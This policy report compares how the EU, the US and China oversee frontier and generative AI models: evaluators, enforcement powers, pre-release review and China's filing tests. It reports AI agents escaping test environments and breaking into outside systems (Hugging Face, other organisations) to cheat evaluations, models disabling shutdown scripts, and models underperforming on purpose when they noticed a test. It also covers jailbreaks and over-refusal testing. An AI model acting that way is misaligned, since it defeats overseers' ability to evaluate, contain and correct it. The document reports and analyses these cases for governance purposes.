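For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It describes its method in a safety framework and its findings in a model report, and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. As with high-risk systems, the developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. It does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model.

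### Outside evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention outside evaluators, and the preamble refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The firm rule comes from the Code, whose signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each systemic risk, with two exceptions. Vice-President Virkkunen nonetheless told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

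A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To show this, the developer must find no new ways in which the model could cause the harm, no relevant difference in design, and scores no higher than the older model's on a set of quick benchmarks. Benchmark scores can therefore release a developer from part of the duty to evaluate, though they rarely trigger that duty. The developer runs these benchmarks itself, and low scores help it qualify for the exemption.

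The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model.

How often developers can use this exception depends on who counts as qualified and independent. In July 2026, the AI Office put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the resulting system for scoring evaluators on both criteria. Evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and have the skills to test models. They should also be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants liked the proposal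 overall but asked for clearer scoring, particularly of financial and managerial independence. Such independence is difficult throughout the market for AI auditors because the developer usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

The scoring system is for evaluators that developers hire. It does not cover experts whom the Commission appoints for its own tests, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules under which the Commission would consider shared ownership, management, staff and contracts before accepting those experts as independent.

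The AI Office is considering a more demanding kind of outside test called embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get long-term access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents, much as employees do. It will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks who should grade these evaluators, whether they should see training data and incident records, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their reports.

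### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, its staff discussed safety practices with developers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In March 2026 an official complained that large developers were reluctant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex.

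Only the AI Office may enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while national authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had four main powers, which vary in severity.

**Information requests.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its test records and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

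Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself when the provider's documents are not enough or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

**Restriction, withdrawal and recall.** Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk if the AI Office's evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little, because nobody can retrieve copies already downloaded.

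Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the limit is 600 million euros. The Commission can also use fines to enforce its other three powers, by fining a company that gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores an order.

The Commission still calls the dialogues its first tool of choice and keeps these powers for cases where talking is not enough.

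### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the agent did this to cheat on its evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests.

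The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The law-firm summary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

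Virkkunen later said that the Commission had sent requests about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, and requests about safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports her statement and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, how they monitor their models after release, and how they protect the models from theft. The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation along with the questions.

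The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about models escaping their test environments. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every such escape, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions.

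Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. An authority that depends on developers' reports will miss incidents the developers don't notice, which is an argument for the authority to test models itself.

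### Enough people to check?

The AI Office needs staff to test models itself, and critics doubt that it has enough. In June 2026 it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan puts the unit that uses the new powers at 36 people. About 10 companies are in the most advanced group, so the unit has roughly four people for each. They have to read the company's safety framework, the report on each model and the incident notices, as well as run tests.

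In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the staff of the current safety unit.

The Commission answers that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency helps them. In August it announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser on testing. The Scientific Panel has 60 members. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it.

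These measures help, but panel members are part-time advisers and cannot replace testers. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) also criticised how the EU chose them. The member states had insisted on at least one expert per country and 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring states. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, would have preferred researchers with direct experience of testing advanced models, wherever they came from. The enforcement steps the Commission has announced so far are information requests. Its first evaluation under Article 92 will be better evidence of its capacity than its staff numbers.

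### Vague terms and small companies

Developers object that the Act's key terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, "state of the art" protocols and "adequately qualified" evaluators, are too vague to follow. A company may find out what they mean only when an authority disagrees with its reading. The Commission's answer is to define them through standards, the Code, guidelines and the scoring of evaluators. Fixed wording would also become outdated quickly, and Paskov and colleagues, who wanted standards, warned that rigid ones could hold back a young field. But this approach works only if the details are ready before the duties apply, and for high-risk systems they were not.

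Small companies bear more of this uncertainty because they have fewer lawyers, and they have fewer sales over which to spread the costs. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act estimated that an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros to bring into compliance and another 3,000 to 7,500 to verify, for a total of 5% to 9% of its value. The study behind the proposal estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up. A large company can spread that cost over many products, but for a start-up with one customer it could exceed the revenue from the first sale.

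The Commission points to the relief the Act gives small companies. Notified bodies must reduce their fees for them, and they may use simpler documentation. The Omnibus also gives all companies more time, and small signatories of the Code can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Fines can still be heavy for small developers of general-purpose models. The limit is 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 100 million euros could owe up to 15% of it.

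The computing threshold protects small companies better than any of these concessions, because few of them can afford a training run of $10^{25}$ operations. Many adapt a larger company's model instead. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

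## The United States in 2026: testing before release under Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, and until June 2026 its government tested models before release only when developers agreed. That month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right now say the government licenses frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary and refuses to publish the seven-page framework that sets its terms.

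### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every frontier developer, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

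In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 5 May 2026 the office, then still CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often handed over versions with weakened safeguards or none. If a public version refuses to write an attack on a bank's software, testing it mostly measures the refusal. Removing the safeguards shows what the model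 could do for someone who got past them.

Staff from other agencies could join the tests, some of which were on classified systems. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI was also working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. The figure of 40 reflects how busy the office was, but not what the results changed. CAISI said the agreements had led to voluntary product improvements and did not mention any launch delayed by an evaluation.

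Staggered release also began as a developer's choice. In April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems. When Anthropic wanted to add another 70, the White House objected. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, officials cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

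### What section 3 of the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the country's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work. They were to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, through the director of NIST.

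The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. In the EU, a developer can estimate before training whether its model will cross the computing threshold. The American benchmark is secret, so American developers have to ask whether their models are covered.

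The framework was to let a developer do the following, in this order:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. Choose, together with the government, the trusted partners who will get the model early.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners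 may have the model to themselves.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

### Nineteen days off the market

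Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its stronger Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that officials had known the company had no other way to comply. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, but this is one side's account, as the nonprofit is suing the government for the framework's release.

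The public knows about the evidence only from officials' remarks to reporters. One official told the news site Axios that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The government seems to have feared a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would give anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer reported that the warning apparently came from Amazon. The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

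A working jailbreak is relevant evidence because it shows the safeguards can fail, but it does not show how much damage the model could do without them or whether other models on the market could do as much. Transformer found no formal test or agreed threshold behind the decision. The order's benchmark could not have been used because the agencies had not built it yet.

Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the motive for the export controls harder to judge. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the controls.

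An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit. Under the "deemed export" theory, giving a foreigner controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States. But a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Bureau has said that potential access to controlled technology is not a release. The Bureau could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Bureau rescinded it in May 2025.

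Mythos 5 became available again first, to a limited set of organisations that agencies had designated as trusted partners. The Bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and they returned to the market on 1 July.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

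While the White House was preparing the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On 3 August an official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details.

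Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying that the framework applies only to the most capable American products and exempts cheaper ones. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it covers models whose developers keep the code private. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that the administration is considering extending it to open models. In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review, CBS News reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

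Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. A week later a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, not even in part. The legal blog Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal itself. The records are:

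- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that could have a covered model before release

The records remain secret, but the index shows that the messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing developers' early customers both before the framework existed and after they had finished it. The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that reached the Office of the National Cyber Director, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials then approve them.

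CAISSI has a role in the framework but has lost much of its standing. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a directive curbing its work. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the White House could soften CAISSI's findings to please the industry, while others think that working closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money.

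### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the argument most fully. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps add up to one, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and because the treatment of Anthropic showed other developers the consequences of refusing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the programme involuntary preapproval.

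In June and July, release depended on the government's consent. OpenAI wanted an open launch, settled for a limited one at the government's request, and widened it after the government approved. Anthropic released Fable 5 against the administration's wishes and then could not offer it for nineteen days. There is less evidence for later models. The withheld messages show that officials kept approving early customers until mid-September, but that is a weaker power than deciding when everyone else can have the model. It is unclear whether any developer has had to wait for approval since July.

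The evidence that models had to meet a standard is much weaker. Officials withdrew Anthropic's models over a reported jailbreak before the benchmark existed, and they cited no test score when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Under the order, the benchmark is used only to decide whether a model enters the process. The order does not state what findings would keep a covered model off the market or clear it for release. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that the administration did not seem to know what safety practices would satisfy it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

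On paper, a developer could refuse to take part. Just Security argues that the order invokes no statute and that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without one. The Brennan Center reads the order as apparently letting a developer release a model after 30 days even if officials still object. The Congressional Research Service's July briefing listed refusals by major developers as a possible gap in the scheme. But Anthropic did refuse a request to pause, according to an official who spoke to Axios. The government then shut down the company's best products by other means. Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration, so other refusals might not end the same way, but a developer considering one would have to take this case into account.

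The government controlled the release of three models in the summer of 2026, partly by request and partly through a power that Congress had designed for other purposes. This fell short of a licensing system, because Anthropic and OpenAI had neither a published requirement to meet nor a set procedure for challenging the decision.

### The case for secrecy

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary, as section 3 provides, and that the government refuses to burden AI companies with heavy regulation. Trump took the same position in September, when he asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary accord.

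There are good reasons to classify the benchmark: its tasks could give attackers ideas, and developers could train on them, which is the usual argument for a held-out test. The Semafor columnist argues that the programme's real use is to give the government an early look at what is coming, for both attack and defence, and that a state would want to keep such knowledge private. The columnist doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a general-purpose model as safe.

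These reasons apply less well to the rules of the programme. A critic who spoke to The Daily Signal could see why the government might classify the tests, but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that in export control the government for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them without learning how the experts tested a product.

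Protect Democracy says it wants the terms of the programme, not the benchmark or the threshold. The government's position on the text has shifted. In August an official told reporters that the text being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone. In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage". It may have classified the text in between, but it has not publicly explained the change.

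### One agency as author and examiner

Under section 3, the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, none of whom can overrule the decision. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also judges whether a particular model meets it. Read strictly, the sentence covers only the threshold, and the framework leaves the judgment of particular models to "the Federal Government". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both roles, and objects that no outsider with the necessary expertise could then catch a mistake. A badly chosen task or a misplaced threshold could go unnoticed for years, since the developers who might complain cannot study the benchmark either.

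The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. Officials would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that adding outside assessors would take time and money but considers this manageable. Time may be the harder constraint, because their work would have to fit into a period of at most 30 days.

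The NSA also has its own interest in the models. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants to use a model for its own operations has a reason to prolong its exclusive access. The 30-day limit restrains this, but only until the trusted partners receive the model.

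### Trusted partners and their rivals

Early access is meant to help defenders. If a new model can find flaws in banking software, the banks should be able to search for them before criminals can. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get such tools where appropriate. A head start of a few weeks may help considerably, although organisations that cannot fix their software quickly will gain little from it.

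The same head start is valuable to any business that uses AI. A software company with GPT-5.6 in June had two weeks to build on it before its competitors could, and those competitors had no published criteria for applying. Just Security reports that lawyers at A&O Shearman advise companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for selection. Protect Democracy adds that independent software developers seem to have no way to get early access. If the partners come from AI developers' customer lists, as the October index indicates, the advantage goes mainly to firms that already buy from the largest AI companies.

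Just Security expects those AI companies to gain as well, because they helped write the rules, can present themselves as the government's chosen partners, and already have the personal access on which the process depends. But Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales to delays, and RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. If Politico's sources are right that the framework exempts cheaper models, it burdens the few American companies at the top of the market, while smaller developers avoid the review but also miss the influence that comes with it.

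None of these writers measures the effects, and two short episodes would provide little data. The Center for American Progress worries more about how a president could use the choice of partners, for example by giving one political party a new model shortly before an election and the other party nothing. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did because the criteria and the partners' names are secret.

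### The bills in Congress

In June the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would stop the president from abolishing the office by order, but it would give developers no new duty to let CAISI test their models.

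*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three later proposals that go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Congress had passed none of them by 4 December.

| Proposal | Backing | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
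| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Any of the three bills would replace the use of export powers with a power that Congress had granted for this purpose. The MONITOR Act would turn the practice of summer 2026 into an open legal requirement, so a developer could no longer release a model first and argue its case afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could still stop a model without a binding federal standard that developers could meet in advance. The lack of such a standard was one of the main complaints about the June decisions.

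The SAFE AI Act would change testing the most, because evaluators inside a company could examine models long before launch. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the unpublished framework could remain the main federal arrangement for testing new models until mid-2028.

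## China: the security assessment required before launch

China publishes much of what the American framework keeps secret, including the risks testers look for, the minimum number of questions and the pass mark. A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must assess the service against these rules and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content.

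Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and a filing. In practice this covers nearly every service open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. The rules do not cover research, overseas products or tools that a company uses only internally.

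### From self-assessment to filing

A company goes through roughly five steps:

1. It registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. It tests its model and training data and writes a report.
3. It submits the report with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company retrains the model and they try again.
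5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, allows a company to do the security assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If the company does it, the legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager who checked the assessment's legality must all sign the report.

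Much less is known about the official tests in the fourth step. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only passed documents to the national CAC. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing to organisations they could not name. All the insiders expected content to matter most. A company can therefore meet every published numerical requirement without knowing what officials will ask its model.

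Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 entries in the Chinese registries, puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the successful filings. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration for products that call a model already on file. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that these are not counts of models or companies.

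### What the company has to test

The 2024 document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T means the standard is recommended, but it is meant to support filing, so a company that ignores it risks a long dispute with the regulator. The text of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

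| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

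The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and updates it monthly. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870.

It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the answers for all 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers must be free of them. At least 90% of answers in a sample of the same size must also pass a software check. The threshold is lower than one might expect for a ban on illegal content because it applies to the model's output before filtering, so users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers.

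A model could score well by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so the standard also tests refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. On a random sample of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

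The standard applies similar limits to training data. The company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

### A cautious chatbot fails

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot and draws the smallest samples the standard allows.

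| Test | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 291 of 300 (97%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| Refuses what it should answer | 24 of 300 (8%) | At most 5% | Fail |

The chatbot is too cautious. It might refuse to explain how the National People's Congress works because the question resembles others that it learned to avoid. The company retrains it to refuse less often, and it now refuses only 12 of the 300 ordinary questions, or 4%. But it now refuses only 282 of the 300 forbidden questions, or 94%, so it fails that test instead. To pass both tests, it has to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

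Luck can decide whether a model near the limits passes. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of all such questions has about a 28% chance of refusing 15 or fewer in a sample of 300, and therefore of passing. If its developer drew three fresh samples, it would have a better than 60% chance of passing at least once. Arena's private tests gave the same advantage to developers with many versions.

The overall average can also hide a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The officials' own tests are a check on both problems because the company does not choose the questions.

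Under the 2024 document, a failed item did not automatically end the process. The company could report the failure, describe what it had tried and explain how it planned to meet the requirement. Officials then had to decide whether that was enough.

### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

The standard mainly tests what a model says to its users. It does not require a company to measure how well the model can break into computer systems or help someone design a pathogen, abilities that worry governments about frontier models. The 2024 document advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in chemical or biological weapons, but included no test for these risks. The main requirements of the 2025 standard omit this passage.

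Chinese authorities have dealt with these dangers in a separate series of frameworks. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* traces the idea to a September 2024 framework, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models disabled their shutdown scripts, or deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test. Others broke out of test environments and entered real systems to improve their scores. The framework warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluation less effective. It proposes research into common criteria for catastrophic risks, so companies could not yet be tested against them.

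Binding rules may come first for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that in a May 2026 policy China named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that they are also building a benchmark for large models, though the concerns it addresses include data leaks and invented answers, which are familiar faults of ordinary chatbots.

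Adding frontier tests to the current filing would still leave two gaps. A company can use a powerful model in its own laboratory without filing it. The registry also mostly records model families rather than individual versions. Qian found, for example, that a single entry covers both DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Moonshot's Kimi models also share an entry, and one of them, Kimi K3, bypassed a British government test environment in August 2026. The standard tells companies to repeat their own assessment after important updates, which is a weaker check than a new review by officials.

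The CAC has moved faster on companion chatbots. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that would require a security assessment when a company launches a human-like service, substantially changes its technology, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds are unusual because they would make a company repeat the assessment even if the model had not changed. The CAC's latest notice includes one human-like service among the new filings.

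### Who can enter the market

The manual checks take fairly little labor. For a text-only service, people have to review 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions, which takes about 93 hours at one minute each. The company also has to maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. But the wait before launch is probably a bigger problem for a small firm. A start-up with one product may earn nothing for five months while it pays its engineers, whereas Alibaba has income from its other businesses.

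The lighter registration helps firms that build on somebody else's model. If an application directly calls a model already on file, the company registers it with the local office, a process that Qian says usually takes two to three months. Between the end of June and the end of October 2026, registered applications grew by 357 and filed services by 257, judging by the June figures in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign firms enter China.

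This arrangement also benefits the owners of filed models. A start-up that adapts an open model for itself needs the full filing, but it can avoid this by becoming a customer of Alibaba or DeepSeek. Both companies helped draft the 2025 standard, along with Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and some younger firms such as MiniMax. Still, Qian found that private firms, not state companies, have dominated both the development and the deployment of models since 2023. The registry lists only the services that completed the process, so it can't be used to count the firms that gave up.

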